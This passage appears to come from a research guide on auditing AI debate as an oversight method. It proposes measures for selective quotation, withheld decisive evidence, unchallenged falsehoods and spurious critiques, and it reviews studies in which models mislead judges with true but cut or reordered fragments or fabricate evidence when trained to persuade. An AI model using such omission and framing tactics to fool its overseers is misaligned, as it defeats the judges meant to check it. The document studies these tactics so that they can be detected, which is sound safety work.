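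More quotation did not make judges more accurate. Human consultancies also lasted longer than human debates, averaging 4.0 rounds compared with 2.7, so judges saw more of the story (5.8% compared with 3.5%), but they were wrong more often. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants need a lot of evidence because nobody trusts their claims, whereas a debater's claim gains credibility when the opponent can't refute it. An auditor can easily measure how long quotations are and how often they are repeated, but these measures don't show whether the judge saw the passages that mattered.

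### Evidence the judge never saw

The best figures on withheld evidence come from tags marking consultancies where the judge could not get key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Researchers applied these tags to 52% of wrongly judged consultancies in the 2023 experiment and 74% in the 2024 one.

These percentages understate the role of withheld evidence in cases where a consultant fooled the judge, because they also count wrong verdicts from judges who disbelieved a consultant with the right answer, and the tag couldn't apply to those. In the 2023 experiment, consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. If they made up half of the 96 consultancies, they succeeded about 19 times, and missing evidence contributed to about 13 of those.

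Khan and colleagues describe how consultants arguing for the wrong answer quoted lines that made it look plausible and avoided lines that would disprove it, even when the judge asked for contrary evidence. A judge who gets no contrary evidence can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or there is none. Careful questioning sometimes worked in the 2023 experiment, but Michael and colleagues expect this to get harder with larger sources and more skilful experts.

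An opponent should solve this problem by quoting the missing passage, and the threat of doing so may even be enough. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each can reveal only one pixel. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge has good reason to believe her. In informal play, lying was extremely difficult against an opponent who knew how to play.

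This only works if the opponent finds and uses the right passage. In debates that judges got wrong, debaters on the correct side often failed to do so. Extra rounds didn't fix this in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds.

These figures don't clearly show how much an opponent helps, because the researchers recorded missing evidence differently in debates and consultancies. If a decisive passage never appeared in a consultancy, they tagged the judge's failure to get it. In a debate, they tagged the correct side's failure to present it. An auditor comparing the two should use the same tag in both whenever a decisive passage is missing.

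### Three measures for one debate

Three measures together cover most of what an auditor needs to know about quotation:

- **Matching quotations:** the share of all quotations, tagged or not, that appear word for word in the source.
- **Decisive passages revealed:** the share of passages that would settle the question that the judge saw, with a separate figure for each debater.
- **Context shift:** the change in a reader's belief when the auditor restores the text around a quotation.

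In the ship debate, two passages would probably settle the question: the captain's log entry, and the rest of the sentence about the crew together with the next sentence, which says that they returned to their posts. The fuel in the bilge supports the leak explanation but might not settle the question alone. The beliefs in the last two rows of this table are invented.

| | Leak debater | Mutiny debater |
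|---|---|---|
| Matching quotations | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Decisive passages revealed | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Belief in a mutiny after reading one quotation | 0.40 (captain on the bridge) | 0.70 (crew's refusal) |
| Belief after the auditor restores the context | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The judge saw one of the two decisive passages. The leak debater missed a chance to reveal the other, probably through lack of skill. The mutiny debater had no reason to reveal either, but it used the first half of the sentence about the crew and stopped just before the part that hurt its case. Cutting the sentence there is much stronger evidence of deliberate omission than never mentioning a passage from another page.

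If the mutiny debater replaces its paraphrase with the exact words, the share of matching quotations rises from 67% to 100%, while the other two measures stay about the same. An auditor who reports only that share would wrongly record an improvement in honesty.

A quotation is misleading only if restoring its context moves readers away from the speaker's answer, as it does for the quotation about the crew. Restoring the text around the captain's night on the bridge reveals the log entry, and belief in a mutiny falls from 0.40 to 0.05. This shift helps the leak debater, whose quotation understated the case.

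To measure the shift, the auditor shows one group of readers the question, both answers and the quotation, and asks for a probability. A separate group sees the same material with the context restored, because asking the same people twice would reveal what the auditor was testing. If readers' answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, then 25 readers in each group give a margin of error of about 0.14 for the shift.

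A third group should see the quotation with a similar amount of irrelevant text from elsewhere in the story, because extra text can change people's confidence by itself. If this group's average belief in a mutiny is 0.66, then 0.04 of the 0.45 shift could have come from adding text. The auditor also has to decide in advance how much context to restore, such as one sentence on either side. Otherwise the auditor could keep adding text until readers change their minds.

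Odds are useful for comparing shifts in probability near 0 or 1. A fall from 0.70 to 0.25 reduces the odds of a mutiny from 2.33 to 0.33, a factor of seven. A fall from 0.98 to 0.90 is eight percentage points, but it reduces the odds by a factor of more than five.

The auditor can repeat the test with the whole transcript. A reader who has also seen the log entry might put the chance of a mutiny at only 0.20, and lower it to 0.12 after the auditor restores the sentence about the crew. The shift for the quotation alone shows how misleading it was, and the shift for the transcript shows how much of that effect remained after the reader saw the opponent's evidence.

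In the whole-transcript test, the reader would choose the leak both times, so counting only changed verdicts would miss the shift. This problem is common with model readers. *SELD* (2026), which studies what gets lost when software shortens a text for a model, deleted a key sentence and, separately, a control sentence. In 63–78% of these pairs, neither deletion changed the model's answer, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the missing sentence was unimportant.

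### Misleading a reader with true fragments

The judge in the digit game was a simple image classifier, but language models can also reach unsupported conclusions from true evidence. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with posts about real news events. The paper distinguishes between local truth, where every fragment is true, and a global lie, where the fragments together make a false explanation more believable than the true one.

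One model selected facts from accurate tweets and wrote a draft that favoured a rumour. A second model split the draft into posts and put them in a suggestive order. A third checked that each post was true and sent the set back for revision if it wasn't persuasive enough. In one case, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. Readers concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts didn't say who died first.

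Fourteen models read such posts and judged the rumour. The commercial models accepted 74.4% of rumours on average, and the open-weight models 70.6%. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, acceptance was 77.0% with the full method, 69.7% without the model that arranged the posts, and 26.8% when a single model did everything. The order of true statements therefore seems to matter, but less than how they are selected and revised.

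These figures probably overstate the danger in a debate. The posts were rewritten summaries, not exact quotations, and some came close to stating the rumour. For a rumour that a gunman had converted to Islam, the draft mentioned reports of a conversion. Some rumours were unverified rather than false, so accepting one was not always a factual error. No opponent supplied the missing facts, and most of the models are now old. The newest, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 42.4% of the rumours, the lowest share of any model.

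A follow-up paper by Hu, He and colleagues (2026), *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested individual posts with a method similar to the context-shift measure. The researchers showed six models each post alone and recorded how much it raised the odds they gave the rumour. They then removed the most influential post from the full set. On average, this cut the odds by a factor of about 15 more than removing a random post did. Counting reversals would have missed most of this effect, because removing the most influential post reversed the model's acceptance of the rumour in only 15.5% of the 223 sets, compared with 4.8% for a random post.

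The same posts had no consistent effect when the researchers inserted them into ordinary reports about the event. A fragment that misleads in one context may be harmless in another, so it makes sense to test quotations both alone and in the transcript.

Hu and colleagues also built artificial worlds in which they knew exactly what the evidence proved. Sets of posts that established a conclusion produced much the same patterns in models' responses as misleading sets did. An auditor therefore can't identify a misleading quotation from its influence alone, because a decisive quotation should be influential too. The auditor can tell them apart only by comparing the quotation with the source text.

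### Choosing the decisive passages

To avoid hindsight bias, two people should read the story and question and separately list the decisive passages before they see any debate, then report how well their lists agree. They can test each passage by showing it alone to people who haven't read the story. A passage might reasonably count as decisive if at least nine in ten of them then choose the right answer.

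Many questions have no single decisive passage. Michael and colleagues chose questions that earlier readers had said required more than one or two sentences of context, so that a debater couldn't easily settle them with one quotation. The auditor needs to list the combinations of passages that would settle such a question. Without the log entry, for example, a reader of the ship story might need both the leaking tank and the crew's return to work. A debater who reveals only one of these has revealed half of the evidence but hasn't settled the question, so the auditor should also report how often the judge saw at least one complete combination.

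An auditor who looks only for single passages can miss a set of posts that misleads collectively. Hu and colleagues' automated monitor checks the whole set. A model labels each post according to whether it establishes a claim, only makes it plausible, undermines it or is irrelevant. The monitor raises an alarm if the posts strongly promote the claim but none establishes it. It flagged 91.1% of 158 misleading sets and only 4.4% of ordinary sets about the same events. Four models' decisions improved by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points after they received its assessment.

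But the researchers also arranged posts in the same suggestive way around 80 claims that were not rumours. The monitor found a post that established the claim in only 38.8% of those sets, so it would probably raise many false alarms. The monitor also doesn't check whether several posts together establish a claim, and questions about a long story often require combining evidence in this way.

Models can suggest decisive passages, but an auditor shouldn't rely on only one model. In *SELD*, some key sentences could be deleted without changing one model's answer. In six of ten model pairings, deleting these sentences changed the other model's answer more often than deleting control sentences did. A passage that makes no difference to one model may therefore still matter to a debate's judges, who may be people.

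### Automatic checks for misleading omissions

Research on misinformation offers some support for the context-shift measure. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares news previews with the full context to find omissions that mislead readers. Missing background was the main cause of wrong inferences, and adding a small amount of it often prevented them. An auditor who restores the rest of a quotation does essentially the same thing.

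An automatic checker needs the source text to do this well, because with only the transcript it has no more information than the judge. In *RCMN* (2026), models that saw a claim and brief information about its context could often tell how readers would interpret it, but they were much less reliable at explaining how the claim misled people, especially when the problem was missing information or a change of context. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a method that states the missing fact in words. This would suit an audit, because a person could look for that fact in the story.

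*Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that further training made language models better at spotting citations in academic papers that are inconsistent with their sources. This could help catch debaters who misreport a passage, but an accurate but incomplete quotation isn't necessarily inconsistent with its source.

A fixed list of evidence makes it easier to separate invention from distortion. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of historical trials at London's Central Criminal Court, each with a set list of evidence. One model acted as prosecutor and tried to persuade another model, acting as juror, to convict. The researchers counted citing evidence that wasn't on the list as fabrication, and distorting a listed item as misrepresentation. Both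 increased when they trained the prosecutor only to change the juror's belief. An auditor could make a similar list of passages for a story. None of the study's eleven types of misconduct covered simply leaving an item out, so the auditor would have to add that category.

Splitting a speech into separate claims can also hide what is misleading about it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that breaking a statement into smaller ones may preserve its truth but lose what it implies. The mutiny debater places the crew's refusal next to the invented story about the mate, and so implies that the crew rebelled. A checker that sees each claim separately will miss this, so someone should also read the speech as a whole.

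The way researchers label their data can also hide omissions from the results. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for detecting deception in models, explicitly counts answers as truthful if they contain nothing false, even if they mislead through selective emphasis, omission of details nobody asked for, or technically true wording. This makes labelling simpler, but a detector that correctly flagged the mutiny debater's cut quotation as misleading would be marked wrong. Missing such cases matters because *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback was associated with more frequent and more harmful use of true but misleading statements.

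## Measuring whether falsehoods are challenged

After identifying which claims are false, an auditor checks how the opponent responded to them. Debate depends on this response, because a debater faces no penalty for a lie if the opponent misses it, attacks it for a bad reason, or attacks it well but fails to convince the judge.

In the invented ship debate, the leak debater corrected the story about the locked cabin but never answered the accusation of forgery, and the mutiny debater never mentioned the wrong day. So the opponents disputed one of the three false claims. The accusation of forgery is also a spurious critique, an objection that alleges an error where there is none. The judge read two objections, one right and one wrong, and could not check either.

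### What counts as a challenge

For each false claim, an auditor can record four things separately:

| Question | Where the auditor finds the answer |
|---|---|
| Did the opponent notice the falsehood? | The opponent's answer to a neutral question outside the debate |
| Did the opponent dispute it? | The transcript |
| Did the opponent give a correct reason? | The transcript and the ground truth |
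| Did the judge believe the opponent? | The judge's answer to a question about the claim |

An opponent that doesn't challenge a falsehood may have missed it or may have decided to use its words on something else. If the opponent is a language model, experimenters can ask it the same neutral question that helps to separate lies from mistakes. If it spots the error then, its silence in the debate was a problem with strategy, but if it doesn't, it would probably not have caught the error in the debate either.

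A reply should count as a dispute only if it denies a particular claim. If "my opponent is distorting the story" counted, a debater could dispute every claim in one sentence.

The reason matters because a debater can attack a false claim with another false claim. If the leak debater had replied that the mate could not have locked anyone in because he had stayed ashore, the debater would have been right to challenge the claim but would have invented the reason.

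To find out whether judges believed a challenge, the auditor can ask them after the verdict, "Did the mate lock the captain in his cabin?" A second group of judges answers the same question after reading the transcript without the leak debater's correction. The difference between the two groups' answers is the effect of the challenge.

A judge can dismiss a challenge that identifies a real flaw. In one of Elasky and colleagues' coding debates, the proposed program printed 4 instead of 1 when the input was 0. The critic named that input in its final speech, but misreported the program's output as 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly answered that the program had a special rule for 0 and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

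### A worked example with 300 claims

In a set of invented debates, speakers make 300 checkable claims, of which 60 are false and 240 are true. The opponents respond as follows:

| | Disputed | Not disputed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| True claims | 48 | 192 | 240 |
| All claims | 84 | 216 | 300 |

The opponents disputed 60% of the false claims (36 of 60) and 20% of the true ones (48 of 240). Because there were four times as many true claims as false ones, only 43% of the disputed claims (36 of 84) were false. A judge who knows only that a claim was disputed should therefore still think it is more likely to be true than false.

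The lack of an objection also gives the judge useful evidence that a claim is true, though far from proof. Of the 216 undisputed claims, 24 (11%) are false, compared with 20% of all claims. The odds that a claim is false therefore fall by half, from 1:4 to 1:8, when the opponent doesn't dispute it.

Reporting only the 60% would reward opponents for attacking indiscriminately. An opponent who disputed all 300 claims would catch every falsehood, but the judge would learn nothing from the disputes.

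The 43% has a different weakness because it depends on how honest the debaters are. Suppose only 15 of the 300 claims were false and the opponents disputed false and true claims at the same rates as before. They would dispute 9 false claims and 57 true ones, so only 14% of their disputes would be right, even though they were no worse at spotting lies. The share of false claims disputed and the share of true claims disputed are safer measures for comparing two debate protocols. The share of disputes that are right is useful for describing the disputes the judge has to deal with.

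Counting disputes also overstates a liar's risk of exposure. Suppose the opponents gave a correct reason in 30 of the 36 disputes, and the judges believed 21 of those reasons. The opponents then disputed 60% of the falsehoods but exposed only 35%. If a debater would lose as much from exposure as it would gain from an undetected lie, a 60% chance of exposure should deter it from lying, but a 35% chance should not.

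These figures depend on accurate claim checking. If a checker found all 60 falsehoods but also marked 24 true claims as false, the opponents would appear to have disputed about 41 of 84 falsehoods, or 49% instead of 60%, because they did not dispute most of the 24 true claims. Even if the checker makes no mistakes, the 60% has a margin of error of about 12 points because it is based on only 60 false claims.

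### Claims that nobody could answer

Some falsehoods go unchallenged because the debate ends. In Khan and colleagues' three-round debates, for example, nobody can reply to a claim that first appears in round three.

An auditor should separately count falsehoods made in final speeches, which opponents have no chance to answer. If 15 of the 24 unchallenged falsehoods in the worked example came in final speeches, the opponents disputed 36 of the 45 they could have answered, or 80%. The 80% measures the opponents' skill, while the original 60% measures how much protection the judge got. A large gap between the two is a reason to change the format, for example by banning new evidence in the last round.

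Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop, so debaters never knew which speech would be their last. The researchers think this kept up the pressure not to lie, and suggest it is one reason their debates worked better than earlier ones that ended after one or two turns.

In 25% of the human debates that judges got wrong (about 6 of 24), the judge ended the debate after one round. The debaters had written their opening statements without seeing each other's, so any falsehoods in those debates went unanswered.

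The scoring gave judges little reason to stop early. A well-calibrated judge who was 90% confident would have gained on average from another round that raised their confidence to 92%, even after the 0.05 penalty. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges also considered the time and effort of another round, which the penalty did not include.

That 25% doesn't show that stopping early caused the errors, because judges may have stopped just as often in easy debates they got right. An auditor can easily check this by reporting the share of debates that ended before anyone replied, separately for correct and wrong verdicts.

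### What is known about missing rebuttals

When debaters did have a chance to reply, they often didn't take it. The debater on the correct side failed to answer the opponent adequately in 21% of the debates that judges got wrong in the 2023 experiment and 26% in the 2024 one.

These tags come close to measuring unchallenged falsehoods, but they cover any unanswered argument, even one with no falsehood in it, so a debater who ignored a fair but weak point would get the tag. They also cover only the correct side's replies, so they miss unchallenged fabrications by that side.

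Michael and colleagues also asked judges how well the debaters "clash with each other's arguments", on a scale from 1 (no clash) to 5 (addressed all arguments). GPT-4 debaters averaged 1.6 and human debaters 2.5. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it helps explain why debate between GPT-4 debaters did no better than consultancy. But GPT-4 is now a very old model. The low human score is more surprising, since most of the participants were competitive debaters.

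A clash rating measures how much debaters engage with each other's points, not whether they catch lies. The judges had not read the story, so they could tell whether a debater had responded to a point but not whether the response was correct. A debater who falsely disputed every true claim could therefore get a 5.

Judges treat a missing rebuttal as evidence. In one human debate, the question was why a Russian spy in a story had sold small arms to the Cubans. One debater argued that he wanted to use them as scapegoats and quoted a passage in which he plants a stolen invoice to incriminate them. The other kept returning to the arms sale. The judge's confidence in the scapegoat answer rose from 60% to 99%, partly because the other debater, in the judge's words, "hasn't contested any of it".

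The judge was right in that case, but the same reasoning would have failed if the evidence had been misleading and the opponent had not noticed. Michael and colleagues hope that once debaters are good enough, judges can treat a lack of refutation as proof. Until then, they suggest that judges could require positive proof from one side, though this gives up some of the power of the 2018 proposal. An auditor's figures for disputed and undisputed claims would show how close a group of debaters is to the point where judges can rely on unrefuted claims.

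Unfounded critiques can also persuade judges. Michael and colleagues report that judges sometimes voted for the wrong answer because the debater defending it convinced them that their opponent had lied. The accusation of forgery in the ship debate could easily have had this effect.

### Training debaters who hardly need to reply

If debate works because of challenges, removing them should make judges less accurate. In the first experiment to do something like this with trained debaters, it made little difference to accuracy.

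Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate QuALITY stories. The model first imitated transcripts of debates between people and between GPT-4 models, then debated copies of itself in two-turn debates where both debaters wrote at the same time.

At each turn, one debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each, producing four versions of every debate. At the end of each version, a GPT-4-Turbo judge trained on human verdicts stated its confidence in that debater's answer. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence across the versions that contained it, regardless of whether the answer was correct. Training then made the model more likely to write the higher-scoring speech of each pair. The researchers did this for both sides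 of 1,252 questions, then repeated the process with the newly trained model.

On 433 new questions, judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated transcripts. Training consultants in the same way did not reliably improve accuracy.

To find out why, Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of showing arguments to the judge. The figures are averages over models from different stages of training.

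| What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The two consultants argue for opposite answers but never see each other's arguments, so neither can challenge what the other says. Judges who read them side by side were still nearly as accurate as judges who read a debate, gaining seven of the nine points of accuracy that debate adds over a single consultant.

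Replies may not explain the last two points either. Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for single-turn debates, where no reply is possible, and judges were as accurate as in two-turn debates. With only one turn, a debate has the same format as a pair of consultants, and the two differ only in how the models were trained. Later in training, judges still reached more accurate verdicts with the models trained for debate. This suggests that competing for the judge's approval improved the arguments, whether or not the debaters answered each other.

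Arnesen and colleagues' analysis of the speeches supports the same conclusion. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the version trained only to imitate transcripts. The trained consultant seemed to quote less, though that result was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted text in its second speech had already appeared in its first. More quotation gives a judge more evidence, but the researchers did not check how fairly the debaters chose their quotations or how many of their other claims were false.

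Arnesen and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effect of replies: either the debaters didn't meaningfully refute each other, or they did and the judge didn't benefit from it. Their experiment can't distinguish between these, but the measures described above could. Finding that opponents disputed few of the falsehoods would point to the first explanation, while finding that they disputed most of them for good reasons without changing the judge's beliefs would point to the second. The false claims may also have been too few or too minor to affect many verdicts.

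One published transcript suggests that refutation may be weak. Two copies of the fully trained model argue about whether a family in a story is travelling to colonise planets or to make money. Both open their second speeches by saying that the other's argument is "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. An auditor who only counted accusations would credit both debaters with a challenge.

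An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is weak by current standards, and a stronger debater might refute much better. But Khan and colleagues used stronger debaters, and extra rounds did not help their judges either. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell significantly after two rounds.

### When the critic speaks first

Elasky and colleagues' 2026 experiment used much stronger models. It also differed in that the critic read the proposer's solution before speaking, so its opening message could already be a challenge. In full debates, the proposer and critic then exchanged two more rounds of speeches.

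Elasky and colleagues removed those two rounds and left the critic's opening in place. In the three pairings of models where debate had helped the judge, verdicts with and without the extra rounds were the same in 94% to 99% of cases, and the judge's overall score did not change by a statistically significant amount. Compared with consultancy, by contrast, debate raised that score by 14 to 16 points, on a measure that averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. (One of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt for the judge.)

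This finding differs from the 2024 one because the experiments removed different parts of the debate. In Arnesen and colleagues' single-turn debates, neither debater had seen the other's argument, so there were no challenges. Elasky and colleagues kept the first challenge and removed only the proposer's defence and the critic's answer to it. Their results suggest that a challenge can help a judge a great deal, but that arguing about it further adds little.

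A judge's error rate can stay almost the same even when many of its verdicts change. For the weakest pairing, with Qwen3.5-35B debating and Qwen3-4B judging, adding the two rounds turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, out of 988 problems. Acceptances of correct and wrong solutions rose by nearly equal numbers, so the error rate fell by only 0.2 points. The proposer's defence apparently made the judge more likely to accept solutions without making it better at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

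Elasky and colleagues also published how often critics agreed with correct and incorrect solutions, which is enough to calculate the measures from the worked example, with whole solutions in place of single claims:

| Critic | Wrong solutions disputed | Correct solutions disputed | Disputes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (logic) | 78% | 1% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (logic) | 49% | 3% | 92% |
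| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | 73% | 5% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | 47% | 4% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 63% | 16% | 67% |

These critics rarely attacked correct work. Their main failing was leaving wrong solutions unchallenged, and Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120B let more than half of them pass. A language model reviewed a sample of these cases and found that in 85% to 100% of them the critic had accepted the proposer's framing instead of going back to the problem itself. Nobody has checked those reviews by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

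Debaters with assigned sides would probably make many more spurious critiques. Elasky and colleagues' critics were free to agree, and in the coding debates they were told they would lose if they disagreed with a solution the judge accepted. A debater who has to defend the mutiny cannot agree, and it gains from any doubt it can raise about the leak. Training can also teach critics to make spurious critiques, as Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to do with a weakened judge.

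Scoring critics on whole solutions is also imprecise. A critic gets full credit for rejecting a wrong solution even if its reason is nonsense, and a critic that approves a correct solution may have accepted a bad step. In a pilot debate about a mathematics problem, the proposer reached the right number, but the critic accepted the main step of the argument without checking it. An auditor who checked each claim would record that the critic had not tested that step.

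### When a debater answers a spurious critique

The extra rounds are still worth reading because they show how critics respond to correction. In one logic debate, the critic, Claude Opus 4.6, rejected a correct grid because it misread a 6 as a 7. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated its mistake. In a coding debate, the critic, Qwen3.5-122B, traced a correct program by hand but left out a line that updates a counter. The proposer pointed this out, and the critic presented the same faulty trace.

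A critic can also give up too soon. In another logic debate, the critic raised a sound objection to a wrong solution but then abandoned the objection. The judge returned to it, checked it against the examples in the problem, and rejected the solution.

An auditor can also use these cases to measure how often debaters withdraw a spurious critique after a correction and how often they abandon a sound one. An honest debater should do the first often and the second rarely. A false accusation is also harder to excuse as a mistake when the critic repeats it after seeing the evidence against it, though the two critics here may have misread the evidence twice.

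An auditor should check that the ground truth is right before calling a critique spurious. Elasky and colleagues found possible faults in 57% of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular test of programming ability. One task asked for a series that matched the number of days in a date range, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the automatic test accepted only nine. If a critic had objected to a nine-day answer, an auditor relying on that test would have wrongly recorded the critique as spurious.

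## Testing whether dishonesty helps a debater win

Challenges deter lying only if a debater that lies wins less often. Dishonesty can help a debater win even when the correct side usually wins. Researchers often point out that debaters win more when they defend the correct answer, but that shows only that the correct answer is easier to defend, not whether honest argument helps a debater defend a given answer.

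### The advantage of the correct side

Khan and colleagues measured the correct side's advantage with a tournament on QuALITY stories. The 20 debaters were versions of four language models. Some wrote up to 32 drafts of each argument and used the most persuasive, while others revised a draft after reading criticism of it. Each debater met four opponents of similar strength, and each pair debated 291 questions, with both debaters arguing each side. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

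The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system chess players use to compare their strength. The gap between two ratings predicts how often each player wins:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Each debater received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. For example, a debater whose rating is 200 points higher on the correct side should beat a copy of itself 76% of the time when it defends the correct answer. Debaters had higher ratings on the correct side, and the gap was larger for stronger debaters.

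These ratings don't show whether honesty helps a debater win, because both debaters had the same instructions, which didn't require honesty. In debates where the judge could ask questions, the prompt even gave the objective as winning, "not absolute honesty". Each rating therefore reflects a mix of honest and dishonest arguments.

Some of the advantage may even have come from honesty on the losing side. Models that had to defend a wrong answer often conceded, despite instructions not to. Conceding is honest, but it almost certainly loses the debate. Khan and colleagues attribute the concessions to training that rewards honesty, and they reduced the problem by choosing tempting wrong answers and rewriting the prompts.

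The team also gave debaters on the wrong side tips on how to deceive. Judges became more accurate, but usually because the debaters admitted that their answer was wrong. Anyone who looked only at the accuracy figures could have mistaken this for evidence that deception backfires.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar tournament with five debaters on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. All five did better when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with skill. The debates had only one turn, so debaters couldn't expose an opponent's lies. The advantage must have come from something else, such as better evidence for the correct answer or the judge's own knowledge.

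Persuaders who talk to people without an opponent also do better when they argue for the truth. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), arguing for a true answer instead of a false one helped human persuaders more than it helped language models. The researchers suggest that this advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive, the opposite of the trend in the QuALITY tournament. This experiment, too, compared true and false answers, not honest and dishonest ways of arguing for them.

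### A score for truth over deception

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) set out to measure how well a method of supervision "advantages truth-telling over deception". They object to using judge accuracy for this. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything it said would be very accurate without supervising it.

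Their alternative is the agent score difference:

log(judge's probability for the true answer after an agent argues for it) − log(judge's probability for the false answer after an agent argues for it)

If a judge gives a probability of 0.8 to a true answer after hearing the case for it, and 0.6 to a false answer after hearing the case for it, the score difference is 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they can come from separate conversations.

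Their small experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer, and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the stronger models arguing before it had a calculator. For the published results, the researchers replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which gives scores between −2 and 2:

| | Score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
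| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

When identical debaters write at the same time, the score difference equals 4p − 2, where p is the judge's average probability for the correct answer. A difference of 1.42 corresponds to an average of 86%. The judge's score without help corresponds to 81%, so most of the correct answer's advantage existed before anyone argued for it.

In this benchmark, a "truthful" agent is one that argues for the true answer. The prompt told debaters to defend their answer "regardless of whether or not you think it is true", and told consultants that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. The experiment therefore measured only which side an agent took. But it would be easy to adapt, because Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues designed their software so that the label for an agent's answer could stand for other good or bad behaviour. A researcher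 could give two agents the same answer, label one honest and the other free to lie, and compare their scores.

### Comparing honest and free debaters on the same side

To find out whether dishonesty helps, a researcher needs two versions of the same debater. The honest version must not say anything it believes to be false, while the free version can say whatever it likes. Both versions debate the same questions, on the same side, against the same free opponent. Suppose they win the following shares of their debates (all the win rates here are invented):

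| | Honest version wins | Free version wins | Gain from being free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct side | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| Wrong side | 18% | 30% | 12 points |

Dishonesty helps debaters on both sides. The judge is right 70% of the time when both debaters are free to be dishonest, so a study that reported only this figure would seem to show that truth wins. But if a coin toss decides the sides, the free version wins 50% of its debates and the honest version wins 42%, so choosing debaters by win rate would favour the free version.

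The opponent's honesty could matter too, so the researcher should also run debates between two honest versions. Suppose the judge is right in 79% of those. By becoming free, the debater on the correct side could raise its win rate from 79% to 82%, and the debater on the wrong side could raise its own from 21% to 34%. Each side does better by being free whatever the other side does. If both choose to be free, judge accuracy falls from 79% to 70%. This is the reverse of the hope expressed in the 2018 proposal, that debaters could do no better than to tell the truth.

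The free version might also win less often than the honest one. Since it is allowed to be honest, this would mean that it lies when lying hurts its chances, perhaps because it underestimates how often the opponent will expose it. That would be good news about that model, but a more skilful liar might still win more often by lying.

A 4-point difference is hard to detect. If the honest and free versions each get 1,000 debates, on different questions, the margin of error is also about 4 points. Using the same 1,000 questions for both versions is more precise, because hard questions then affect both equally. If the results differ on 120 questions, and the free version wins 80 of those and the honest version 40, the margin of error is about 2 points.

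Comparing the win rates of debaters that lied and debaters that didn't in existing debates would take less work, but it could easily give the wrong answer. Debaters may lie most when they have little evidence and are likely to lose anyway. Lying would then be correlated with losing even if every lie improved the debater's chances.

### Keeping the honest debater strong

The comparison is fair only if the honest version debates as well as the version that is free to lie in every other way. The simplest approach is to add a rule against false statements to the honest version's prompt, but it might then concede when assigned the wrong answer. To prevent this, a researcher could give both versions a rule from the prompt that Carro and colleagues used in 2026, which forbids debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statement. The honest version would then defend its answer with the best true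 evidence available.

The researcher also has to decide whether the honest version of the debater may mislead. If the rule forbids only false claims, the debater can still mislead the judge by cutting a quotation short. The researcher could measure how much debaters gain from misleading quotations by testing a second honest version that must also quote fairly.

The researcher can have the model write many drafts, then discard those that contain false claims and use the most persuasive of the rest. This avoids relying on the model to follow a rule. Khan and colleagues' software already rejected drafts that were too long or too short, so it would need little change.

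Both versions must have the same number of drafts to choose from after filtering. In the QuALITY tournament, GPT-4-Turbo choosing from four drafts won 46.6% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo choosing from sixteen. A filter that left the honest version with four drafts and the free version with sixteen could therefore produce most of a 4-point gap by itself. If 40% of drafts pass the filter, the honest version has to write about 40 drafts to have sixteen left.

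Mistakes by the checker also weaken the honest version. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, it will reject about a third of drafts that make eight claims, even when all eight are true, and it will reject short or vague drafts less often. To measure this effect, the researcher can add a third version that is free to lie but has as many drafts rejected as the honest version, with the same numbers of claims in them, regardless of whether the claims are true. If this third version wins less often than the ordinary free version, the filtering itself makes it lose some debates.

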